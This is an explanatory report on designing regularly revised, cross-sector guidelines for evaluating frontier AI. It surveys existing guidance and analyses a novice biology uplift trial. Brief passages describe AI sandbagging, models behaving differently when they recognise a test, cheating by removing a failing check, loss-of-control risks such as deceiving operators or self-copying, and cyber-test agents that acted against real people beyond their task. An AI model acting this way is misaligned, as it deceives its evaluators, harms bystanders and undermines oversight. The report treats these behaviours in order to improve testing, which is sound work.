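# Designing periodically updated, cross-sector evaluation guidelines for frontier AI models

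## What are evaluation guidelines for frontier AI, and why would they need regular revision?

Evaluation guidelines for frontier AI are written instructions for testing the most capable AI models. They cover which tests to run, how to run them and how to report the results. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and outside researchers have published a growing number of such guidelines, nearly all voluntary. A more demanding proposal is for people from industry and academia to draft a set of guidelines together and revise it on a schedule, so that one dated edition is always in force and everyone knows when to expect the next.

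Written guidelines matter because test results are sensitive to how the tests are run. Two teams can test the same model for the same danger and reach different answers because one worded its questions better, gave the model more computing time or set a lower pass mark. Without shared guidelines, a regulator or customer cannot easily tell whether the two results conflict.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so a model stops qualifying once it falls further behind. Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, were frontier models in the summer of 2025 but no longer are.

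An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. For example, a tester might give a model a faulty program and check whether it finds the fault. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about laboratory work on viruses. People in the field do not yet agree on these words, so any joint guideline would have to begin with a glossary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of ten government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests and acknowledges that others would call that a benchmark. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for the examination of companies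 as well as models.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives an example in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A model may respond differently to a question about homemade fireworks than to one about an explosive device, although both probe for the same dangerous information. A tester who tried only one wording could miss information the model can provide.

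Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability or tendency it claims to measure. A written quiz on growing cells, for instance, is weak evidence that a model can help somebody keep real cells alive. A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to tell them apart, as when five models all get 98% of the answers right. Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. One remedy is to keep the questions hidden, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did in a voluntary testing programme launched in summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

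### How guidelines differ from standards, laws, safety frameworks and audits

A guideline is voluntary advice. A recognised standards body issues a formal standard after a set procedure, and organisations can then claim to conform to it. A guideline can develop into a standard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements but hopes to help establish practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". In the United States, private companies and their experts lead the writing of standards. NIST reaffirmed this approach in a January 2026 report on how to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals.

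Laws on AI testing are binding but tend to say little about method. NAAIMES notes that the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (test results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Someone still has to specify what counts as demonstrating these for a given kind of test. Voluntary guidelines can do this, which gives them more weight than their voluntary status suggests.

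A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The developer applies these rules itself and can change them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) called this approach "responsible capability scaling". Under it, the developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if it reaches a threshold without those safeguards in place.

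In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims, and gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate and whether the company meets the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues stress that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against. Evaluation guidelines could supply some of these standards but not all, because the audits proposed in the same paper cover information security, the company's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions, and testing a model reveals little about any of those.

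### Five layers that age at different speeds

Evaluation guidelines have five layers, which go out of date for different reasons.

| Layer | What it contains | What puts it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Aims that hold for any test, such as measuring only the risk that AI adds | Rarely anything; a change in the purpose of testing |
| Methods | Study designs, elicitation techniques, statistics | Better techniques and new kinds of AI system |
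| Test sets | The tasks and questions themselves, with their pass marks | Saturation and contamination |
| Risk thresholds | The result that should trigger safeguards or a pause | New evidence about the harm or about the safeguards |
| Reporting forms | The facts an evaluator must disclose | The discovery that some undisclosed setting changes results |

Test sets probably become outdated fastest and principles slowest. The UK government's 2023 advice to let independent evaluators test models before release still seems current, but a question set from that year would be of little use for ranking today's best models.

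The layers are easier to see in a real study. One worry is "uplift", which means that a model lets a novice carry out laboratory work that would otherwise take training and could be misused to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

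The choice of comparison group fits the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation that evaluators consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what a web search already offers. A control group with no internet access would have exaggerated that risk, and the same reasoning will apply to any future model.

The methods were those of a medical trial. The researchers assigned participants at random, registered the main outcome in advance and kept the people who judged the samples ignorant of which group had produced them. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Each of these choices could have gone another way, and the craft is young. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, devote a whole paper to the methodological problems of uplift studies, and NIST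 put out its own first draft on the subject only on 24 November 2026. The draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under Executive Order 14434.)

The test's five tasks included accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a model virus, and each had a measurable pass mark. So few people passed the pipetting test at the start that on the second day the team added an easier milestone to let them move on. After the study, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, citing experimental constraints. The drafters of a general guideline should expect to make adjustments too, since these specialists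 had to adjust their own test within a few weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Whether a 1.4-fold increase is alarming depends on the risk threshold, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful. A trial alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad the outcome would be and how many people might attempt it. A guideline has to include a figure for the threshold or state that none has been set.

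How much of this readers learn depends on the reporting form. A form with room only for "no significant difference" would have left out much of it. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The form also needs a place for the exact models, because the line-up changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 joined on 7 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

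The trial also raises a problem of construct validity, because benchmark scores may not measure how much a model helps novices. The team had picked models that scored well on biology benchmarks, yet those models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A guideline based only on benchmarks would probably have overstated how much the models helped these participants. But better-trained users might get more from the same models, so a guideline based only on this trial could understate that help.

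### Why a single edition would not do

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results on models that companies had released by the summer of 2025. They warn against using the figures to estimate worst-case risk at the frontier, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The results were already becoming outdated when they were published, but another team could reuse the trial's design with newer models. This is the main argument for keeping the layers separate, so that a maintainer can replace the tasks without reopening the principles.

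New tasks will not always be enough. UK AISI wrote in October 2026 that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In 2023 the UK government had already recommended tests during training, but the institute still counted practices for the development stage among the most urgent gaps.

Revision has drawbacks, however. Each change to a test makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones, and a developer halfway through an evaluation needs to know which version applies. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. That is sensible for a finding about one system, but guidelines must stay fixed for longer than a few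 weeks to be useful.

### Why "cross-sector"

People from industry and academia draft cross-sector guidelines together, often with government and civil society, because each side lacks something the other has. Developers hold the models, their training records and much of the practical knowledge of how to get the best results from them. Only a developer can give a tester a version of a closed model without its safeguards. But developers also compete on speed and market position while judging whether their own products are safe enough to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Academics and other outside evaluators have fewer commercial stakes, so their findings are more credible, but they often have too little access to assess the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts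 part of this point and advises evaluators to consult subject experts throughout a test.

The novice trial is an example of this mixture. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders. The funders had no authority over the design, but each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Nothing in the paper suggests that this biased the results, which include much that is awkward for both optimists and pessimists. Still, joint work does not remove conflicts of interest, because companies that help write guidelines will have a say in the tests by which others judge them.

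### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The UK government published its paper on emerging processes on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper listed nine kinds of safety practice, including model evaluation, as options for a handful of leading companies and not as policy, and it said the list "will need updating regularly". That autumn a group of scientists proposed "living guidelines" for generative AI under scientific control. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, first posted draft guidelines on the deliberate misuse of models in July 2024 and had a second draft out for comment in January 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page. The international network of government institutes formed in November 2024, and in June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now CAISSI, after a further renaming). A draft on benchmark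 testing, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, came out in January 2026. In July the international network completed its first best-practice document, around a meeting in Seoul with industry and civil society, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the US government had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models without disclosing the document or its metrics. The British plan for technical best practice followed in October and the American draft on uplift in November.

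Combining these separate efforts into a single, lasting set of guidelines would require four design decisions. The drafters would have to decide which capabilities and risks to test for, and how much detail to specify for each test. They would need a rule for revising the guidelines, including what should trigger an early revision. They would have to keep the people who write and apply the guidelines independent while giving them access to the models and records they need. Finally, the guidelines would need to be maintained by a body with enough standing that developers take notice.

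## Which guidelines exist, who wrote them and what do they leave out?

Governments, developers and independent evaluators each wrote their guidelines mainly for their own purposes, so the documents overlap on some subjects and barely cover others.

Governments give the most detailed advice on method. NIST has drafted AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and the NAAIMES best-practice document covers the same subject. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the association's member developers look for dangerous capabilities. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI lists requirements for evaluations in Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter.

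Other groups have worked on related problems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, wrote AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which outsiders test models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on safety. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

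| Document | Who drafted it | For whom | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | A US government centre, drawing on its work with AI companies | Technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Set objectives, choose and run benchmarks, analyse and report the results | Every kind of evaluation except automated benchmarks |
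| NAAIMES best practice (July 2026) | Ten government institutes | Third-party evaluators | Choose existing tests, elicit the model's abilities, run the tests, keep logs and fix errors | Eight subjects, including agents, safeguards and human uplift |
| Frontier Model Forum report (April 2025) | The developers' association | Developers that apply safety frameworks | Compare models, test for missing skills, simulate threats | Safeguards, alignment, monitoring after release, third-party assessment |
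| EU code, Appendix 3 (2025) | Independent experts, after wide consultation | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Valid and reproducible tests, strong elicitation, tests of safeguards, outside evaluators | Detailed test methods |
| AEF-1 | Third-party evaluators | Evaluators and the developers they test | Minimum terms for independence, access and transparency | How to run the test itself |
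| AILuminate | Companies, universities and civil society | Makers and buyers of chatbots | Put a chatbot through a fixed set of prompts and grade its answers | Dangerous capabilities behind the safeguards; agents |
| Singapore's starter kit | A government agency | Teams testing AI applications | Test the whole application for safety and reliability | Severe risks from frontier models |

### Two government guides to benchmark testing

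AI 800-2 and the NAAIMES document both cover automated tests, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers, often using a second AI model as the judge. These tests are quick to run and easy to repeat on many models. NAAIMES expects new third-party evaluators to attempt them among their first tests.

CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre, published a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The centre based the draft partly on its experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations, which gave those organisations some indirect influence. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the comments influence the final text, because the centre said it did not plan to publish them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact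 in the US government for testing, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign regulator may therefore hesitate to treat the document as neutral, although none of this makes its technical advice wrong.

The draft is probably still not final. NAAIMES was still citing the initial public draft in July, and NIST's December list of the centre's updates included no final version, although this is weak evidence because the list also omits the draft.

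AI 800-2 divides an evaluation into three stages: deciding its purpose and selecting benchmarks to match, designing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University reviewed the draft practice by practice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They liked the structure and strongly supported the advice to release transcripts (the full records of what a model did during a test), which NIST classes as an emerging practice. They objected that the draft concentrates on capability and neglects reliability.

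The difference matters most for AI agents, models that use tools and take a series of actions on their own. An agent with a 70% success rate might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, in which case its operator can avoid assigning it those tasks. If the failures instead fall on different tasks each time, the operator cannot tell which tasks are safe to assign. One benchmark run cannot distinguish these cases. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to repeat each task, reword the instructions and check whether the agent can predict its own failures. They studied 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally.

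The researchers call their findings preliminary, and companies have released much stronger models since. Their point about scope still holds, because it concerns what a single run can reveal. But acting on it would be expensive, since five runs cost about five times as much as one. The NIST draft mainly treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Guideline writers could reasonably ask for repeated runs when an agent will work unsupervised and accept fewer when a person checks each result.

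NAAIMES wrote for a narrower readership, third-party evaluators who use existing tests. As part of the preparation, network members met company representatives and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February. NIST noted that this early consensus reflected many of its own centre's efforts. At almost every stage, the finished July guide refers readers for more detail to AI 800-2, an American draft that may still change.

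NAAIMES tells evaluators that, before looking at any benchmark, they should write down the purpose of the evaluation and a precise definition of what it measures, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They should then survey the public benchmarks, read some of the questions where possible, and check the difficulty and the risk of contamination. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate the evaluation can distort the choice of benchmark towards abilities that a machine can easily score. If an AI judge grades the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

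For fair comparisons, NAAIMES recommends scoring every model by the same rules, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

Much of the advice on elicitation warns against tuning prompts and reporting the score on the same questions, because a higher score may only show that the prompts fit those questions. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, using 70–80% of the set for tuning and saving 20–30% for the reported result. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that very large sets can use a smaller share for tuning. Splitting a small benchmark this way could leave too few questions to tell two good models apart. A benchmark with 100 questions would leave about 25 for the reported score, and if a model answered half of those correctly, the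 95% margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way.

During the test, evaluators should begin with small trial runs, keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the settings and the company that serves the model. They should number each version of the test, as programmers do with software, so that anyone can trace a result to the version that produced it. They should also look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online or removing a check that the model is failing. Because a fault in how a provider serves the model can lower its performance, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but an evaluator whose independence matters should be able to explain a difference without adjusting the setup until it disappears.

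NAAIMES leaves some problems open. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, without mentioning that it has noticed. The network also does not rank the steps by priority for evaluators who lack the resources to complete them all. The French member institute addressed the second problem in a companion paper. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper advises evaluators to first identify which decision the results will inform and which findings would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

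### Eight subjects outside the international document

NAAIMES states how much it excludes. It refers evaluators to other publications for some of the excluded subjects but offers nothing for the rest.

| Excluded subject | What it involves | Does NAAIMES point to other guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard or red-team testing | Attacking an AI system to find weaknesses in its protections | No |
| Agentic evaluations | Testing models that use tools and carry out long tasks | Yes |
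| Expert capability assessment | Using specialists to judge whether a system can do professional work | No |
| Propensity evaluations | Measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | No |
| Human uplift studies | Measuring whether AI helps people do a task better than existing tools do | Yes |
| Open-world evaluations | Trying models on long tasks in real settings instead of on a fixed test set | Yes |
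| Building new evaluations | Writing the tasks and the scoring rules | No |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a score means | No |

Agents are only partly excluded, since NAAIMES says many of its practices also apply to them. It doesn't cover the extra work they require, such as building an isolated environment in which an agent can run code without doing damage. The network says it may cover the excluded subjects in future publications, and UK AISI expects agents to receive particular attention next.

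NIST has begun to fill some of the gaps itself. AI 800-2 covers agents and how to report results, and its companion, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's November draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, covers human studies. Another draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations build their own tests. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, as an alternative to using the same tests for everyone. That may suit a hospital or a bank buying an AI system, but it is less suitable for comparing frontier models, because two organisations with different objectives would build different tests.

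These drafts came out at different times. NIST (2026) took comments on AI 200-2 from 7 August to 6 October, months after comments on AI 800-2 had closed and weeks before the uplift draft appeared. An outside evaluator who wanted complete guidance would have to assemble it from several documents, each with its own scope and some with their own vocabulary. Even together, these documents contain little about propensities, which matter once a model is capable of causing serious harm, because the risk then depends on whether it would.

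### How developers say they test for severe risks

In the Frontier Model Forum's approach, developers and outside experts first describe how an attack enabled by a model could unfold, which is called threat modelling. They then choose evaluations relevant to that scenario. The Forum's report focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

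It describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one poses no greater biological risk. If the older model needed safeguards, the same reasoning can work for an equally capable new model that will have similar safeguards.

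A bottleneck assessment focuses on a particular skill that most attackers lack. For example, experts might believe that novices fail to make biological weapons because they cannot do the laboratory work, so the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through it. If it cannot, the bottleneck remains and the risk stays low. This conclusion depends on the experts having identified the right obstacle.

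A threat simulation depends less on that assumption. People attempt a large part of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares the two groups' success. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this design.

Relative comparison is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier. The most capable model has no equally capable, already cleared predecessor to be compared with, so its developer will often need a bottleneck assessment or a threat simulation. The NAAIMES document covers automated tests, which work well for comparing models and can contribute to a bottleneck assessment, but it doesn't cover threat simulations with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that automated evaluations often don't fully show what a model can do, while expert red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and produce evidence closer to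 real conditions. Governments have therefore agreed on methods for the tests that probably matter least when a new frontier model is close to a danger threshold.

It made sense to begin with benchmarks because far more organisations can run one than can organise a trial of that kind, and new evaluators need a practical starting point. NAAIMES also recommends using automated tests alongside other kinds, as a baseline or for screening. It would be a problem, though, if a customer or regulator mistook compliance with the document for a full assessment of severe risk.

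The developers' report also excludes methods for testing new safeguards, determining whether a model is aligned (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), monitoring harm after release and conducting third-party assessments. Outside evaluators who want to run a threat simulation have to look for the general design in this report, even though it was written for developers, because the document written for outside evaluators leaves the subject to others.

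The Frontier Model Forum's earlier *Issue Brief* on types of safety evaluation partly covers safeguards. It distinguishes tests of a model's maximum capability, before the developer adds protections, from tests of what users can still get out of it afterwards. It advises developers to repeat the safeguard tests after training the model further, changing the protections or adding a tool. But the brief is a classification, and it doesn't set a minimum number of attacks to try or a pass mark.

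The report's authorship affects how much it can require. It mainly reflects the practice of the association's members, and it allows that any method that rigorously links evidence to a conclusion about safety may be equally valid. Almost any serious effort by a developer could meet that standard. But some of the report's recommendations do limit the companies' freedom, such as separating the people who assess a model from the people who build it, and making clear who must act on the results.

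### Requirements without methods, and methods for other risks

Appendix 3 of the EU code covers more topics than the NAAIMES document or the developers' report, but in less detail. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Under the appendix, developers should run valid and reproducible tests, elicit a model's abilities as thoroughly as a realistic attacker could, check that safeguards work, give qualified testers enough time and resources, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. It leaves most choices of method to the developer. The NAAIMES document doesn't help with checking safeguards, which are outside its scope.

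AEF-1 covers the arrangements around a test, including the evaluator's independence and the access the developer provides. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations, issued in May 2026, gives the view of a company whose models outsiders test. Such documents can determine whether an evaluation is credible, but a well-protected evaluator can still choose a poor benchmark.

AILuminate is the clearest example of joint drafting. Working groups with members from companies, universities and civil society developed the benchmark, and MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024. It tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts, some of them secret to prevent contamination, and grades how often the answers are unsafe across 12 hazard categories. Because it measures what a finished product says to its users, a model with dangerous knowledge could score well by refusing reliably. The grade would show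 little about what a determined attacker could extract.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been adapting their software-testing standards to AI systems in general. NIST has outlined a proposed standard on AI testing, in which organisations define their objectives, derive requirements from them and decide which requirements they can feasibly test. Such standards give companies a common process but are too general to specify how to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

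Asian guidelines pay more attention to products in everyday use. NAAIMES cites Singapore's starter kit on practical choices, such as whether it is worse for a hiring tool to miss strong candidates or to let weak ones through. According to UK AISI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute has also written a companion paper for the network on testing whole systems instead of the model alone. Japan's AI Safety Institute organises its guide around ten perspectives, including toxic output, privacy and robustness. China's basic security requirements for generative AI services, first issued in 2024, call for providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern unlawful, discriminatory or infringing content.

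### Does any document combine all three features?

The proposal for joint guidelines has three essential features: authors from both industry and academia, scheduled revisions, and a focus on frontier risks. None of these documents clearly has all three. AILuminate has mixed authorship and numbered versions, but it covers the everyday behaviour of chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum addresses severe risks, but it represents developers. NIST and NAAIMES consulted industry but kept the drafting within government, and their benchmark methods are general and would apply equally to tests of biology knowledge and customer service.

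The US government has not published its framework for evaluating frontier models, so academics and third-party evaluators cannot check its methods or adopt them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit to obtain the policy. The government responded with 132 pages of records, which in Marcus's view revealed the framework only "very partly".

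The EU code comes closest to a periodically updated, cross-sector guideline for evaluating frontier models. Its drafters consulted widely, it concerns the most severe risks, and the AI Act directs the European Commission's AI Office to encourage its review and adaptation, although the Act sets no dates. But the independent experts who wrote the code consulted industry rather than drafting it with them, and the code describes what a good evaluation must achieve without explaining how to carry one out.

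## Which capabilities and risks should the guidelines cover?

The EU code specifies which dangers a developer must always look for, while the guides to benchmark testing leave this open. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the compulsory subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers' own safety frameworks only partly overlap with that list. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Half of these frameworks include the automation of AI research, which the code's list does not. Adding it to the code's four subjects gives joint guidelines five candidate domains.

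### Five domains and the harm behind each

A domain belongs in the guidelines because it could lead to a harm that nobody can safely test directly. The concern with a model that answers questions about viruses, for example, is that somebody could use the answers to make a weapon, rather than the answers themselves. The test score is a proxy for that danger.

| Domain | Harm that the tests stand for | Developers' frameworks that include it (of 12) | Compulsory in the EU code? |
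|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A novice makes a known weapon, or experts make a new one | 11 | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Attackers automate their work or reach targets, such as essential infrastructure, that were beyond them | 10 | Yes |
| Automation of AI research | AI advances so fast that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them | 6 | No |
| Loss of control | An AI system deceives its operators, sabotages their work or copies itself to other servers | 5 | Yes |
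| Manipulation | Somebody uses AI to sway people on a large scale, for example in an election | 2 | Yes |

The counts group similar labels from METR's comparison. For example, Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts towards both AI research and loss of control. Cohere's entry on malware does not count towards cyber attack.

The companies' near-agreement on weapons and cyber attack was not independent, so it is weaker evidence than eleven separate judgements would be. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and sixteen companies each promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, so later authors could borrow from earlier examples.

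The lists differ most on manipulation. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included it, although the EU code makes its inclusion compulsory. The UK's AI Security Institute has published large experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, so lack of a method is a poor reason to leave manipulation out. Deciding what size of effect should cause alarm is harder. An experiment can measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, but whether that shift damages an election also depends on the media, rival campaigns and how long the effect lasts.

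Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the automation of AI research, which is not itself a harm, because it could make every other threat develop very quickly. The company would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, or if the company expected it to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought on the earlier trend. For example, if effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. No question set can measure this, so evaluators need the company's own records.

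Frameworks that cover the same domain can still define danger differently. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological and chemical threats compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. The frameworks also differ on who counts as a novice. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave people with an undergraduate science degree as an example, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. The same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, so joint guidelines would have to specify both the baseline and the type of user for each domain.

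Brundage and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Their categories are intentional misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Weapons and cyber attacks count as misuse, and loss of control counts as unintended behaviour. By their assessment, the EU code fully covers every category except social phenomena. Company policies fully cover only information security, and the main laws in California and New York do not cover social phenomena at all.

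To look for gaps in their list, the researchers reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms involving AI. Their categories covered every case except those that involved no frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little damage. This is good evidence about harms that are already happening, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, which enter an incident log only after they occur. The categories also omit slow structural changes, such as people losing skills as they hand over more analysis to AI, though a test of a model could hardly measure those.

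The five domains are more useful for organising tests, because virologists and security engineers need separate instructions even though both study misuse. Brundage and colleagues' categories make it easier to spot omissions. The clearest omission from the five domains is harm to people who become dependent on a chatbot or are encouraged by it to hurt themselves.

### From knowledge questions to human trials

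Within a domain, evaluators can choose from tests that range from quick to realistic. These tests differ greatly in cost and in what evaluators can conclude from them.

Knowledge questions are the lowest level of testing. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, tests knowledge of topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that might interest a malicious user. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a signal available partway through training, which is how well the model predicts scientific text. A low score on knowledge questions is reassuring only if the evaluator has ruled out refusals and deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. If the score is high, the model has relevant knowledge and the evaluator should move to the next level of testing.

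Bottleneck tests come next. A model that can supply the missing skill removes one obstacle, but others may still stop the attack.

Simulated threats are the next level up. In cybersecurity, an AI agent can attempt an entire attack on a practice network without human help. Evaluators have had to make such tests harder quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models managed apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience.

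Realism can also make a test dangerous. To mirror a real attacker's tools, the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. Guidelines that call for realistic cyber tests should therefore also set security conditions for them.

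Human uplift trials are the top rung. They are slow and expensive, but they measure directly whether a model helps novices succeed.

The ladder works best for weapons. Studies of manipulation need human participants almost from the start, because persuasion is an effect on people. Loss of control doesn't involve a model helping a novice, so evaluators test for the component skills instead. For instance, the AI Security Institute has used simplified tests of whether an AI system can copy itself from one computer to others.

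Evaluators don't have to run the tests in a strict order. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run several kinds of test at once, and that a human trial can check whether the experts chose the right bottleneck. The novice biology trial shows why this check is useful.

### The novice biology trial, task by task

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not significantly change how many novices completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a model virus. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no written procedure. They chose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

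The results for individual tasks were less uniform. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which was a statistically significant difference. This comparison needs some caution, because people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave. The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

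When assembling DNA, by contrast, AI users asked for their first materials earlier than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for a routine procedure but did poorly when the task required exact analysis. A single score for "biology" would have hidden that difference, which is a reason for guidelines to call for results on each step of a threat.

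Experts also misjudged how novices would perform in the trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only nine of the 153 participants did. Cell culture was expected to be hard because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expected. If specialists can misjudge which steps stop a novice, a bottleneck test based on their judgement may assess the wrong step.

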